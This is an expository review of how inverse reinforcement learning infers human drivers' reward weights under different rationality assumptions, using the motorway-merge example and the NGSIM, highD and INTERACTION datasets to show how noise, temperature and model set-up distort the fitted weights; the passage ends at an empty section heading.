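# Rationality assumptions in reward models of human drivers: noise, risk, planning limits and delay

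## What does it mean to explain driving by a reward?

A reward model of a driver is a formula that scores each way of driving through a situation by how well it serves the driver's goals, usually safety, comfort and progress. Researchers fit such formulas to recordings of real drivers to find out how much each goal matters to them. Designers of automated vehicles then use the fitted formulas to predict how nearby drivers will respond to the vehicles.

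The main alternative to a reward model is imitation learning, which does without goals. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) describes it as learning a direct mapping from the driver's situation to the driver's use of the steering, throttle and brake. A reward is appealing because it may carry over to conditions that nobody has recorded. If a driver's goals stay the same when the road changes, the analyst can work out the new behaviour from those goals.

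A driver on a motorway ramp wants to join the traffic, and a gap opens. Entering it saves time, but the car behind may have to brake hard. Waiting spares the other driver but leaves less ramp. This is an interaction under the definition adopted in *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which requires two road users to behave as if each is considering that both may want the same piece of road at the same time. The paper treats drivers in a social interaction as rational maximisers of utility, the economists' word for reward. Whether drivers really maximise utility is an empirical question, and the answer affects what we can infer about their goals from a recording of the merge.

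### From a merge to a weighted sum

The state of the scene at any moment is the position and speed of every car and the length of ramp left. In each state the driver picks an action, which here is some steering and acceleration. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from the top of the ramp to the motorway lane, and a policy is the driver's rule for picking an action in each state.

A feature is a measured property of a stretch of driving, such as speed, distance to the car ahead, or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Most driver models add the features up:

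R(ξ) = w₁f₁(ξ) + w₂f₂(ξ) + … + wₙfₙ(ξ)

Here ξ is a trajectory, each f is a feature and each w is a reward weight, which measures how much the feature counts for the driver. A feature that the driver dislikes gets a negative weight. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) gives interpretability as the reason for choosing a weighted sum, though human preferences need not take this form.

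The features vary from study to study. For comfort, *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (2021) uses (a/a_max)², the square of the driver's acceleration as a share of the maximum, which penalizes one hard press of the pedal more than several gentle ones. For safety, it uses the distance to each obstacle, capped at a fixed safe distance so that extra room beyond that adds no reward. The merge also needs a term for the other driver. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes one alongside travel efficiency, comfort and risk aversion. This term measures the inconvenience that a plan imposes on others, for instance by making them brake sharply to yield.

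Doubling every weight leaves the ranking of trajectories unchanged, so only the ratios between weights are meaningful as trade-offs. From these ratios, the analyst can hope to learn, for example, how many seconds of delay the driver would accept to spare the car behind a given amount of braking. The ratios also depend on the units of the features. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) divides each feature by its largest value in the dataset before fitting, so that speeds and accelerations share a scale from zero to one. Weights from that study are not comparable with weights on accelerations in metres per second squared, or with weights on features scaled by the largest values in another dataset.

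Given the reward weights, a computer can search for the best trajectory. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the weights from observed trajectories. Economists developed a closely related method, dynamic discrete choice, to infer preferences from sequences of decisions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields independently arrived at much the same equations.

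### Why a late merge has several explanations

Suppose that entering the gap at once would save four seconds and make the car behind brake at 3 m/s². Write w_T for the value of a second saved and w_B for the cost of each 1 m/s² of braking forced on someone else. Entering scores 4w_T − 3w_B and waiting scores zero. The driver waits. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

If the driver weighs everything correctly and always takes the better option, then 3w_B is at least 4w_T, and the driver would give up at least 1⅓ seconds to spare the other car 1 m/s² of braking. Such a driver seems considerate or cautious.

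The same recorded late merge supports three other conclusions about the weights under different assumptions about the driver. If the driver looks only a moment ahead, so that just one of the four saved seconds counts, waiting shows only that 3w_B is at least w_T, and the lower bound drops to a third of a second. If the driver reacts slowly, the gap may have closed before they could press the pedal, in which case they had no choice to make and the merge gives no bound. An error-prone driver may even have preferred to enter and misjudged the moment.

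Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that more recordings of the same kind do not remove the problem. They split a person into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases and mistakes. Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because we can choose a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward is.

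In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, a driver who wants safe merges and plans well behaves exactly like a driver who wants dangerous merges and reliably picks the worst way to get them. Watching the driver in more environments does not show which explanation is right. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either, because the reversed pair of reward and planner is about as simple as the sensible pair, and some absurd pairs are simpler still. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst has to make assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation alone cannot supply.

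The theorem grants the analyst complete ignorance about planners, and nobody who studies drivers is that ignorant. It is safe to rule out people who crave collisions and are bad at having them. Once the researcher narrows the candidates to a short list of plausible planners, data can start to discriminate among them. Each entry on such a list is a rationality assumption, a rule that links the driver's reward to the driver's actions. The main families are these:

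- A perfect maximiser always takes the option with the highest reward.
- A Boltzmann-rational driver takes better options more often than worse ones, and a number called the inverse temperature (β) sets how consistently.
- Under cumulative prospect theory (CPT), a driver judges outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, minds a loss more than an equal gain, and gives small probabilities too much weight.
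- Other accounts of risk have the driver attend mainly to the worst outcomes, or accept danger up to a personal limit.
- A driver with a short planning horizon ignores consequences beyond the next few seconds, and one with a reaction delay responds to the road as it was a moment ago.
- In level-k reasoning a driver assumes that others think one step less deeply, while in a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) every driver is Boltzmann-rational and expects the others to be so.
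- In evidence accumulation a driver gathers noisy impressions of the gap until they reach a boundary, and only then moves.
- Combined models impose limits on perception, attention and planning together and let the driver do as well as those limits allow.

Choosing the wrong rationality assumption is called misspecification, and some wrong assumptions are worse than others. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), inference that assumes perfect optimality is not robust to any misspecification, whereas inference that assumes Boltzmann rationality is robust to many kinds.

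### What the recordings contain

Much of the evidence on these assumptions comes from overhead video. The oldest of the three main collections here is NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation), which the US Department of Transportation recorded in 2005 and 2006 from cameras on tall buildings. It gives the position of every vehicle each tenth of a second, according to *Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) Vehicle Trajectories and Supporting Data*. Its two motorway sites, both in California, cover 500 to 640 metres of road and 90 minutes in total. Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018) warn in *The highD Dataset* that the raw NGSIM trajectories include collisions that never happened and physically impossible accelerations. These errors matter particularly for reward models, which usually represent comfort by acceleration and jerk, because they distort the weights fitted to those features.

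Krajewski and colleagues built the highD dataset to improve on earlier ones. They flew a drone beside German motorways at six locations and extracted the trajectories of about 110,000 vehicles from 16.5 hours of video. The drone flew high enough that drivers hardly noticed it, so the recording did not change how they drove. It flew only in sunny, windless weather between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., and half of the vehicles are in view for less than 13.6 seconds. The dataset also contains little merging, because only three of the 60 recordings include a merging lane.

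INTERACTION is the richest of the three datasets for studying merging. Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2019) report in *INTERACTION Dataset* that it covers 10,933 vehicles in about 133 minutes at two merging sites, one in Germany and one in China, as well as roundabouts and intersections in several countries. It contains near-collisions and one slight collision, whereas NGSIM and highD have very few close calls. Zhan and colleagues captured more of these events by choosing busy places and rush hours. The data therefore suit a study of conflict, but reward weights fitted to them describe drivers under pressure and may not hold for the same people when the roads are quiet.

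Overhead video records each car passing once and does not show who is driving, where the driver is looking or whether the driver is late for work. A driver who waits because of a lasting preference therefore looks the same as one who waits because of a moment's distraction.

Simulator experiments partly address that problem, because the experimenter can set the gap and the approach speed and have the same person repeat the same merge many times. But the driver is in no danger. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, point out that the top-down computer simulations common in this field give people no sense of risk, no feeling of motion and no view of an approaching car growing larger. People can behave differently even in realistic simulators, so a loss-aversion estimate from a simulator measures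 how they respond to simulated crashes.

Field records from instrumented cars follow one driver over a long period on real roads, so they are the natural source of data on speed choice. However, the drivers know they are being recorded and may adapt their behavior. Zhan and colleagues add that when the only equipment is a GPS unit, surrounding vehicles that lack one are not recorded, so it is hard to tell whether a driver slowed down for another car. Researchers can use such records to learn how fast someone likes to drive, but can learn little from them about which gaps in traffic that person refuses.

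### How to compare two assumptions fairly

A study that compares rationality assumptions should hold everything else constant, including the features, the drivers and the situations. If the new model has a better measure of crash risk than the old one, it may do better for that reason alone, and the result would not be evidence about how drivers think. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* gives its own model and the baselines the same features.

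It helps if the richer model contains the simpler one as a special case. Rawat and Rust show that as the noise in a softmax choice rule (the formula behind the Boltzmann-rational driver) shrinks to zero, the rule becomes perfect maximisation. A researcher can then fit the noise level and see whether the estimate is close to zero. Similarly, a loss-aversion factor of one or a reaction delay of zero seconds gives back the simpler model, and both values can be estimated from data. But because the richer model contains the simpler one, it can always fit the training data at least as well, so a better fit to that data is weak evidence for the richer model.

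The remedy is to fit both models on some drivers and score them on others. The usual score is the likelihood, the probability that the fitted model assigns to what those other drivers did. Over 100 independent merges, a model that gives each observed decision a probability of 0.7 has a log-likelihood of about −36, against −51 for a model that gives each a probability of 0.6 (higher is better). The data have to be split by driver rather than by moment, because two frames from one merge are nearly identical, and fitting a model to one frame and scoring it on the other would hardly test it on new data.

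A model of a perfectly rational driver does badly on this score because it gives zero probability to every choice but the best, so a single imperfect merge rules it out. Rawat and Rust call this statistical degeneracy. Since the model fails so easily, beating it is little evidence for another model. It is more informative to compare a model that adds only noise with one that also includes something else, such as a delay or a distorted view of risk.

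An average error in metres can also mislead. Siebinga and colleagues note that a predicted path may be only slightly to one side of the real one and still hit the car in the next lane. They first check whether the model makes the same manoeuvre as the human, and only then how closely it matches the human's timing and safety margins.

### Good predictions from wrong weights

A model can pass all these tests with the wrong weights. Rawat and Rust give the extreme case, a "reward" equal to the logarithm of the probability with which the driver takes each action. It reproduces the behaviour perfectly but differs from the true reward because it combines the driver's tastes with the driver's expectations about the future. There are endless less obvious cases. For example, if the driver receives a bonus for reaching some state and loses it, suitably discounted, on leaving, the reward changes but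 every choice stays the same. The difference shows only on a different road, where the same bonuses lead to different behaviour.

A short, fixed list of features removes much of this freedom, but it can also make the fitting fail. Siebinga and colleagues rebuilt a well-known IRL driver model with four features (speed, lane-keeping, staying on the road and collision avoidance) and fitted it separately to each of 5,581 changes to the left lane in highD. The fitting failed for 2,302 of them. In nearly all the failures, the procedure was drifting towards a positive weight for departing from the desired speed, which would mean that the driver preferred not to travel at that speed.

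They put each of the other 3,279 fitted models back into the situation it came from and gave it the exact future positions of the neighbouring cars. All the human drivers had changed lane in these situations, but only 40.2% of the models did. Another 26.7% crashed, 15.0% left the road, and the rest stayed in lane.

Many of the crashes came from a low weight on collisions. The collision feature penalized a fixed zone around each car, and the human drivers had steered into that zone on their way to the left lane, so the model could only account for their driving by giving collisions a low weight. Taken at face value, that weight describes people who hardly mind crashing. It gave the model little reason to avoid the car ahead, and the model ran into it. Siebinga and colleagues blame the feature for measuring danger by distance. They argue that changing the zone's shape or size would not solve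 this, and suggest a feature based on time to collision, the time until a car would hit the one ahead if both kept their speed. They also note that the model planned only a fifth of a second ahead, which is too short for it to gain anything from overtaking a truck. Their experiment did not vary this planning horizon, so it cannot show how much of the failure came from a bad feature and how much from a bad rationality assumption. They also did not test on held-out drivers, which should have made a good result easier to get and so makes the failure more telling.

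Observing drivers under different conditions gives better evidence about the weights. On a single ramp, caution and slow reactions may produce the same late merge. If the gap becomes visible two seconds earlier, the slow driver should merge in time and the cautious one should still wait. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that enough data from two environments with sufficiently different dynamics would determine the reward up to a constant. The proof takes the rationality assumption as given. If that assumption is wrong, the second environment may expose the error, since no single set of weights will fit both, but it does not by itself show which assumption should replace it.

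## How does the noisily optimal driver model recover reward weights?

A widely used method for fitting reward weights to recorded driving is maximum-entropy IRL. It assumes a Boltzmann-rational driver, for whom the probability of a trajectory ξ grows with its reward:

P(ξ) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z

Z, often called the partition function, is the sum of exp(βR) over every trajectory the driver could have taken. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Doubling the inverse temperature β has the same effect as doubling every reward weight, so researchers often fix β at 1, and the fitted weights then include its effect.

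The driver on the ramp now has three possible trajectories (the numbers are again invented). Entering the gap at once saves four seconds and makes the car behind brake at 2 m/s². Merging behind that car saves one second and makes nobody brake. Waiting until the end of the ramp saves no time and makes nobody brake. With a weight of 1 on each second saved and −1 on each 1 m/s² of braking, the rewards are 2, 1 and 0. At β = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives a probability of 0.67 for entering at once, 0.24 for merging behind and 0.09 for waiting.

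Many probability distributions over trajectories would reproduce the average features of a driver's recorded trajectories. The exponential form, called the Boltzmann distribution, has the highest entropy among them, meaning it is as spread out as those averages allow. This makes it a cautious choice for an analyst who knows only the averages, but it is not evidence that drivers' errors follow this pattern.

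### Fitting the weights

To infer the weights, the analyst looks for the values that make the recorded trajectories most probable. With β = 1, the log-likelihood of a set of recordings is

L(w) = Σᵢ [ w₁f₁(ξᵢ) + … + wₙfₙ(ξᵢ) − log Zᵢ ]

where ξᵢ is the i-th recorded trajectory. Each recording has its own Zᵢ because each scene offers different alternatives. The derivative of log Zᵢ with respect to a weight is the average of that weight's feature over the alternatives, each counted by its probability. The gradient for weight k is therefore

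∂L/∂wₖ = Σᵢ [ fₖ(ξᵢ) − Σ P(ξ′) fₖ(ξ′) ]

The inner sum runs over the alternatives ξ′ in scene i. The gradient is the observed feature minus the expected feature, so if a driver saves less time than the current weights predict, the weight on time should fall.

Suppose the driver in the example merged behind the other car. The observed features are one second saved and no braking. Under the current weights, the expected features are 2.9 seconds saved and 1.3 m/s² of braking, so the gradient is −1.9 for time and −1.3 for braking. A step of one tenth of the gradient changes the weights from 1 and −1 to 0.81 and −1.13, which raises the probability of merging behind from 0.24 to 0.38. The computer repeats these steps until the observed and expected features agree. When the list of alternatives is fixed, the log-likelihood has no local maxima below the global maximum, so the starting weights do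 not affect how well the final ones fit.

One merge is too little data to determine the weights, because the computer can keep enlarging them and bring the probability of that merge closer to 1. Researchers therefore usually penalize large weights, and when the dataset is small, the estimated weights depend partly on the penalty.

Agreement on the averages is also a weak test. Someone who drives at 25 m/s half of the time and 35 m/s the other half has the same average speed as someone who always drives at 30 m/s. A reward whose only speed feature is speed itself cannot distinguish the two drivers.

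### Noise in plans and noise in actions

The formula above puts the noise on whole trajectories. Huang, Wu and Lv interpret this psychologically in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a driver who imagines several plans, evaluates each and then carries one out. Each plan lasts five seconds, so a driver who picks a poor one must follow it for that long.

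The alternative is to put noise on each action, as economists do in dynamic discrete choice. At each moment, a driver in state s picks action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q is the immediate reward of the action plus the value of what can follow. In this model, a driver who makes a small error can correct it a moment later.

The two versions give the same probabilities if the driver allows for noise in later choices and each action has a predictable result. In the ramp example, suppose the driver first chooses whether to enter or hold back, and after holding back chooses whether to merge behind or wait for the end of the ramp. If the driver allows for noise in the second choice, the value of holding back is log(e¹ + e⁰) = 1.31. The driver then enters at once with probability 0.67, as before, and the other two probabilities are also unchanged. But a driver who expects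 to choose perfectly later values holding back at only 1. If that driver is in fact noisy both times, the three probabilities become 0.73, 0.20 and 0.07. An analyst who fits one version to a driver of the other kind will get somewhat different weights.

When outcomes depend partly on chance, the whole-trajectory formula also gives extra probability to trajectories in which the other car happens to yield, simply because the driver prefers them. This treats the driver as able to choose how other people respond. Noise on actions avoids this problem, because the driver chooses only the action and other traffic determines the rest.

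### Summing over every possible trajectory

A real driver chooses from a continuum of trajectories. If the driver sets steering and acceleration ten times a second, a five-second plan consists of 100 numbers. No computer can evaluate the reward at every combination of these numbers, so the analyst has to approximate Z.

One solution is to sum over a limited sample of candidate trajectories. Huang, Wu and Lv give the driver up to eleven target speeds, from 5 m/s below to 5 m/s above the current speed, and up to three lanes. A smooth polynomial curve connects the current state to each target. This gives at most 33 candidates, which cover the main manoeuvres but leave out others, such as braking and then speeding up again within the five seconds.

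Levine and Koltun proposed a local approximation in 2012, which Wu, Sun and colleagues describe in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*. It replaces the reward near the recorded trajectory with a quadratic function. The exponential of a suitable quadratic is a bell curve, whose integral has an exact formula. With β = 1 the log-likelihood becomes

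log P(ξ) ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log det(−H) − (n/2) log 2π

Here n is the number of action variables, g is the slope of the reward at the recorded trajectory, and H is the matrix of the reward's second derivatives, which describes how sharply the reward curves. The formula favours weights that put the recorded trajectory near a sharp peak in the reward, where g is close to zero.

Suppose the reward for driving at speed v is −½k(v − v*)², where v* is the speed the driver wants and k is the weight. The model then predicts normally distributed speeds with mean v* and variance 1/k. If the driver's observed speeds have a standard deviation of 2 m/s, k is 0.25; if it is 1 m/s, k is 1. A steadier driver therefore gets a higher weight, which implies more concern about speed, although that driver may simply have better control of the pedal.

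The quadratic covers only trajectories close to the one the driver took. If the driver stayed in lane, the sum includes small variations on staying in lane but not overtaking on the left. Sampled candidates can include both manoeuvres. Wu and colleagues also report that the local method was sensitive to noisy data and badly chosen features, because it needs the second derivatives of the reward.

Some studies use a cruder shortcut and consider only the best trajectory instead of averaging over all of them. In the ramp example, the expected time saved would then be 4 seconds instead of 2.9, so the gradient would be wrong unless the driver was nearly optimal.

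### One reward per driver or one for all

Huang, Wu and Lv applied the sampling method to 15 minutes of NGSIM traffic on the US-101 motorway. Their features were speed, forward and sideways acceleration, jerk, closeness in time to the cars ahead and behind, collisions, and the braking that a plan forces on other vehicles. They chose 100 vehicles, half of which changed lane, and fitted a separate reward to each. They also fitted one shared reward to 150 trajectories from 20 vehicles.

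The error for each reward was the distance between the driver's real position after five seconds and the closest endpoint among the reward's three most probable candidate trajectories. In the test scenes, the average error was 2.07 metres with a personal reward and 2.68 metres with the shared one. A combination of two standard traffic formulas, one for following a car and one for changing lane, had an error of 4.50 metres, and assuming constant velocity gave 4.99 metres. These last two methods made only one prediction each, so part of their disadvantage comes from the scoring.

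The advantage of personal rewards is also weaker evidence than it appears. Each vehicle was in view for 50 to 70 seconds, which the researchers cut into 50 five-second pieces, 35 for training and 15 for testing. These pieces total 250 seconds, so they must overlap heavily, and much of each test piece also appears in the training data. Each personal reward was therefore trained on most of the drive used to test it, whereas the shared reward was trained on a sample of 20 vehicles. The gap of 0.6 metres reflects both lasting differences in drivers' preferences and the personal rewards' fit to one particular minute of traffic.

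The main test also made prediction somewhat easier for both kinds of reward. Neighbouring cars followed their recorded paths unless the driver's plan got in their way, so the model had information about the future that the driver lacked. When the researchers forecast the neighbours' movements instead, the errors rose to 2.32 metres for personal rewards and 2.72 metres for the shared one, and the gap between them shrank by about a third.

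The learned weights showed that avoiding risk from the cars ahead and behind was important to most drivers, while the importance of speed, comfort and consideration varied. For one driver who weighted speed above comfort, the model gave a probability of nearly 75% to the overtaking manoeuvre that the driver then made. Huang, Wu and Lv fixed the weight on collisions at −10 because this gave better accuracy than learning it, so that weight is not a finding about drivers' preferences.

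Removing the feature for forcing other drivers to brake raised the test error from 2.07 to 2.20 metres with personal rewards and from 2.68 to 3.41 metres with the shared reward. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) had already found, also with NGSIM data, that adding a courtesy feature to the cost function helped it reproduce human driving. Both results could reflect goodwill towards other drivers, or a wish to avoid being hit from behind by someone who fails to brake.

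Other work supports, in principle, giving drivers separate rewards. *Driver Digital Twin for Online Prediction of Personalized Lane Change Behavior* (2022) fitted cost weights to 19 trips by one driver and 20 by another. The weight on acceleration was 0.696 for the driver the study calls cautious and 0.425 for the one it calls more aggressive. Two drivers are too few to show how preferences vary in a population. In *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020) learn a distribution of rewards, so that drivers can differ without each needing a separate model.

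### Weights from a roundabout

Wu and colleagues report their fitted weights as numbers. They took recordings of American roundabouts from INTERACTION and separated cars driving freely from cars merging in front of or behind another vehicle. For free driving they had 80 training and 33 test trajectories, and for merging 150 training and 83 test pairs of cars. They scaled the weights so that forward acceleration always counts 1:

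| Feature that the driver avoids | Driving freely | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| Forward acceleration or braking | 1 | 1 |
| Forward jerk | 0.363 | 0.007 |
| Departure from the speed limit | 0.14 | 0.102 |
| Sideways acceleration | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Closeness to the other car | not used | 0.007 |
| Being as far from the crossing point as the other car | not used | 0.022 |

Wu and colleagues infer that drivers pay less attention to jerk when they interact with others. The jerk weight fell by a factor of about 50, but the merging data came from a different roundabout and the merging model had two extra features. Jerk and acceleration also tend to rise together in a hurried manoeuvre, so the fit can shift weight from one to the other with little loss of accuracy. Comparing the same drivers on the same roundabout with and without other traffic would test whether interaction reduces their attention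 to jerk.

On held-out trajectories from the same kinds of scene, the predicted path was on average 0.21 metres from the real one in free driving and 0.07 metres in merging. These errors are far smaller than those on NGSIM, partly because they are averaged over the whole path, while Huang, Wu and Lv measured only the end point, where errors are usually largest. On a road layout absent from the training data, the error rose to 0.74 metres in free driving and hardly changed in merging.

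In free driving, the local approximation had a path error of 0.23 metres, almost as good as the 0.21 from sampling, but its log-likelihood was −662 against −239. The position of the best path depends only on the ratios between the weights. The likelihood also depends on their overall size, since larger weights concentrate more probability on the best paths. The local method may therefore have found reasonable trade-offs but the wrong amount of noise. However, Wu and colleagues computed every likelihood over candidate paths from their own sampler, which favours weights trained on such paths.

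### How the set-up changes the weights

All these fits share one rationality assumption, but their weights also depend on choices unrelated to how rational drivers are, such as which candidates are listed. If the list in the ramp example gains a second way of entering at once that differs from the existing one by a few centimetres, its reward is also 2. The formula treats it as a separate option, which raises the total probability of entering at once from 0.67 to 0.80. If drivers in fact enter at once 67% of the time, the fitting has to cut the reward for doing so from 2 to 1.31, even though only the density of the list has changed.

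Wu and colleagues reduced this problem by dividing the range of feature values into bins and resampling until each bin held about the same number of candidates. The log-likelihood on test data improved from −259 to −239 in free driving and from −557 to −516 in merging. The path error fell from 0.26 to 0.21 metres in free driving but rose slightly in merging.

Omitting candidates affects the recovered weights as much as duplicating them. Wu and colleagues generated only collision-free paths, reasoning that drivers consider only safe ones. Their weights therefore describe how people choose among safe trajectories. Excluding collisions already accounts for most of the concern for safety, so the small weight of 0.007 on closeness to the other car does not show that drivers care 140 times less about safety than about smooth acceleration.

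The analyst's model of other cars also affects the list of candidate plans. When Huang, Wu and Lv made neighbouring cars follow their recorded paths regardless of what the driver did, some plans that would have worked in real traffic ended in simulated crashes. With those plans ruled out, personal rewards fitted the training data better, with an average error of 1.53 metres instead of 1.57, but did worse on the test scenes, at 2.15 metres instead of 2.07.

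The recovered weights can also be distorted when no candidate matches what the driver did. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* generates 10 to 30 candidates per scene and treats the one that ends nearest to the real trajectory as the driver's choice. Huang, Wu and Lv instead represent the human trajectory by a smooth polynomial with the same start and end, because real jerk is too irregular for any candidate to match. Their weight on jerk therefore reflects the smoothness of the polynomial, so a driver who jabs at the pedal looks as smooth as one who reaches the same end point without doing so.

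Dividing a feature by its largest value in the dataset can distort the recovered weights if the fitting penalizes large weights. Suppose the largest squared acceleration is 4, and a tracking error adds a single value of 25. Every other scaled value shrinks to less than a sixth of its former size, so the weight must become 6.25 times as large to describe the same preference. The penalty then holds down this enlarged weight more strongly than the others, which shifts the recovered trade-off. Without the penalty, the analyst could simply convert the weight back. Dividing by fixed constants avoids the problem because one bad frame cannot rescale the other values. The 2022 planning study uses 5 m/s² for acceleration and 10 m/s³ for jerk.

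The recovered safety weight also depends on how the model defines the safety feature. Huang, Wu and Lv measure the danger from the car ahead as exp(−h), where h is the headway, the time in seconds that the driver would need to reach that car's present position. The 2022 study uses exp(−h²). Both features equal 0.37 at one second and approach zero at long headways, but no single conversion factor links their weights. For example, a driver might give up a certain amount of speed to lengthen the headway from two seconds to three. That change lowers exp(−h) by 0.086 and exp(−h²) by only 0.018, so the squared version needs a weight 4.7 times as large to describe the same driver. For a change from one second to two, it needs a weight only two thirds as large. An analyst who switched from exp(−h) to exp(−h²) could therefore wrongly conclude that drivers in light traffic had become far more cautious.

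The safety feature of Wu and colleagues decreases with distance instead of time. Each extra metre cuts it by 63%, so it depends almost entirely on the closest passes.

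## Can a driver's temperature be measured?

Temperature, or 1/β, measures how randomly a driver chooses. From a recording of a driver's choices, an analyst can estimate β only in combination with the reward weights, not separately.

The driver on the ramp had three options with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, which gave probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at β = 1. Doubling β changes these to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and so does doubling every reward weight. We therefore can't tell from the driver's choices whether they care twice as much about everything or are twice as consistent.

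The general result follows from comparing any two trajectories A and B. The partition function cancels, which leaves

log[P(A)/P(B)] = βw₁[f₁(A) − f₁(B)] + … + βwₙ[fₙ(A) − fₙ(B)]

and β never appears without a weight beside it. In the example, the log odds of merging behind rather than waiting are 1, and these options differ by one second saved, so βw_T = 1. The log odds of entering at once rather than waiting are 2, and these options differ by four seconds and 2 m/s² of braking, so 4βw_T + 2βw_B = 2 and βw_B = −1. More recordings would make both products more precise without separating β from the weights.

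The ratio between the weights is −1 for any β, so the analyst can still recover the trade-offs and predict the same driver's behavior in the same conditions. But the analyst cannot tell whether one driver is more consistent than another, or whether a driver becomes less consistent when tired.

*Pride and Prejudice* (2026), a model of lane changing, follows the usual convention of setting β to 1. Sun and colleagues let the analyst choose β, and the choice hardly affects their predictions because they predict only the single best trajectory. Fixing β alone is harmless because it only sets the unit of reward. But *Pride and Prejudice* also fixes the collision weight w at −10. Fixing both makes a claim about drivers because it sets the product βw for collisions, which data could contradict.

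### What could fix the scale

One option is to measure reward in familiar units. If a second saved is worth 1 by definition, the ramp driver has a β of 1 per second, and an advantage worth one second multiplies the odds of choosing an option by 2.72. Comparing drivers this way assumes that a second is worth the same to all of them. Suppose the driver is late for work and cares twice as much about time as before, but is just as consistent and just as reluctant to force others to brake. The products of β and the two weights are now 2 and −1. With the weight on time fixed at 1, the analyst finds a β of 2 and a braking weight of −0.5, and wrongly concludes that the driver has become more rational and less considerate.

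We can also assume that the reward stays the same while β changes. If the ramp driver's products are 1 and −1 when alert and 0.5 and −0.5 when sleepy, then β has halved. We can partly test this assumption, because a change in β must scale every product by the same factor. If only the braking product had shrunk, the driver's priorities would have changed. But even a uniform change could mean that sleepy drivers care less about everything. The method also gives only the ratio between the two values of β.

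Outside evidence about the size of the reward could help more. If drivers rated how good or bad each option was, the analyst could take the differences in reward from the ratings and estimate β from the choices. Any error in the ratings, including differences in how people use the scale, would affect that estimate. Response times might serve the same purpose, since people tend to take longer to choose between options of similar value.

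### Temperatures fitted to lane changes and turns

Several studies of driving estimate β, usually with a quantal response equilibrium model. Arbis and Dixit (2019) apply such a model to lane changing and interpret its noise as drivers' errors in perception.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling bounded rationality in discretionary lane change with the quantal response equilibrium*, let the noise change during a manoeuvre. They fitted their model by maximum likelihood to NGSIM recordings of drivers who changed lane to gain speed or find better conditions. Holley, D'sa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the Lane-Change Reactions to Merging Vehicles for Highway On-Ramp Simulations*, give the formula, which in terms of temperature is

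T(t) = T_end + (T_start − T_end)e^(−δ(t−1))

The starting temperature depends on the traffic density in the target lane, and δ sets how fast the temperature moves towards its final value. Wang and colleagues found that drivers became more rational as the decision went on, which they attribute to drivers' growing awareness of their surroundings. They report that more than 91.5% of the model's predictions matched what drivers did.

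Holley and colleagues report that the payoffs in this model are weighted sums of each driver's acceleration and the braking needed to avoid a crash, and that Wang and colleagues concentrated on optimising the temperature. If Wang and colleagues held the payoff weights fixed while doing so, those weights set the scale for the temperature. The finding that temperature falls over time requires only that the weights stay constant throughout the manoeuvre. But they may change, because a driver halfway into a lane change has more to lose from a wrong move than one who is still considering it, and rising stakes would lower the estimated temperature just as rising rationality would.

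Fitting the temperature cannot correct a model whose weights favour the wrong option. Holley and colleagues adapted the model to motorway drivers who can stay in lane or move over when a car merges in front of them. In 4,113 such encounters in the United States and Germany, only 3.3% of drivers moved over, but the adapted model predicted a lane change in most cases. With two options, changing β only moves the probability of the option with the higher payoff between 50% and 100%. Where the model favoured a lane change, therefore, no value of β would make staying the more likely choice. The researchers left β unchanged and refitted the payoffs, adding a term for preferring the current lane. With this term, the model correctly predicted 97.2% of the held-out drivers who stayed in lane, compared with 51.4% without it.

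In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let β depend on the distance to the point where two paths cross. They used 819 moments from drone video of two Florida intersections, in which one driver was turning left across the path of another going straight. Their payoffs for safety, efficiency and right of way run from 0 to 1, and the three weights for each combination of actions add up to 1. This fixes the scale, because no two options can differ by more than 1 in total payoff. At β = 2, for instance, the best option can be at most e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the worst.

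On this scale, β rose steadily as the driver going straight approached the crossing point. For the driver turning left, it peaked 12 metres before the crossing point and then fell. Some of the steady rise could come from the payoffs, which depend on the time to reach the crossing point. A driver at 10 m/s who speeds up by 1 m/s arrives 0.36 seconds sooner if the crossing point is 40 metres away, but only 0.09 seconds sooner if it is 10 metres away. If the same normalisation is used at all distances, the options' payoffs differ less near the crossing point, and β has to rise to keep the choice probabilities the same.

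The model correctly predicted 78.8% of left-turning drivers' actions and 78.5% of the other drivers' actions in the test data. These figures are probably optimistic, because Lian and colleagues kept the parameters that scored best on that same data. They compared the fitted model with a Nash equilibrium, in which both drivers are perfectly rational, but only on travel time, fuel use and collisions in simulated traffic. They did not test whether a β that varies with distance predicts drivers' actions better than a constant one.

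### What a fitted β absorbs

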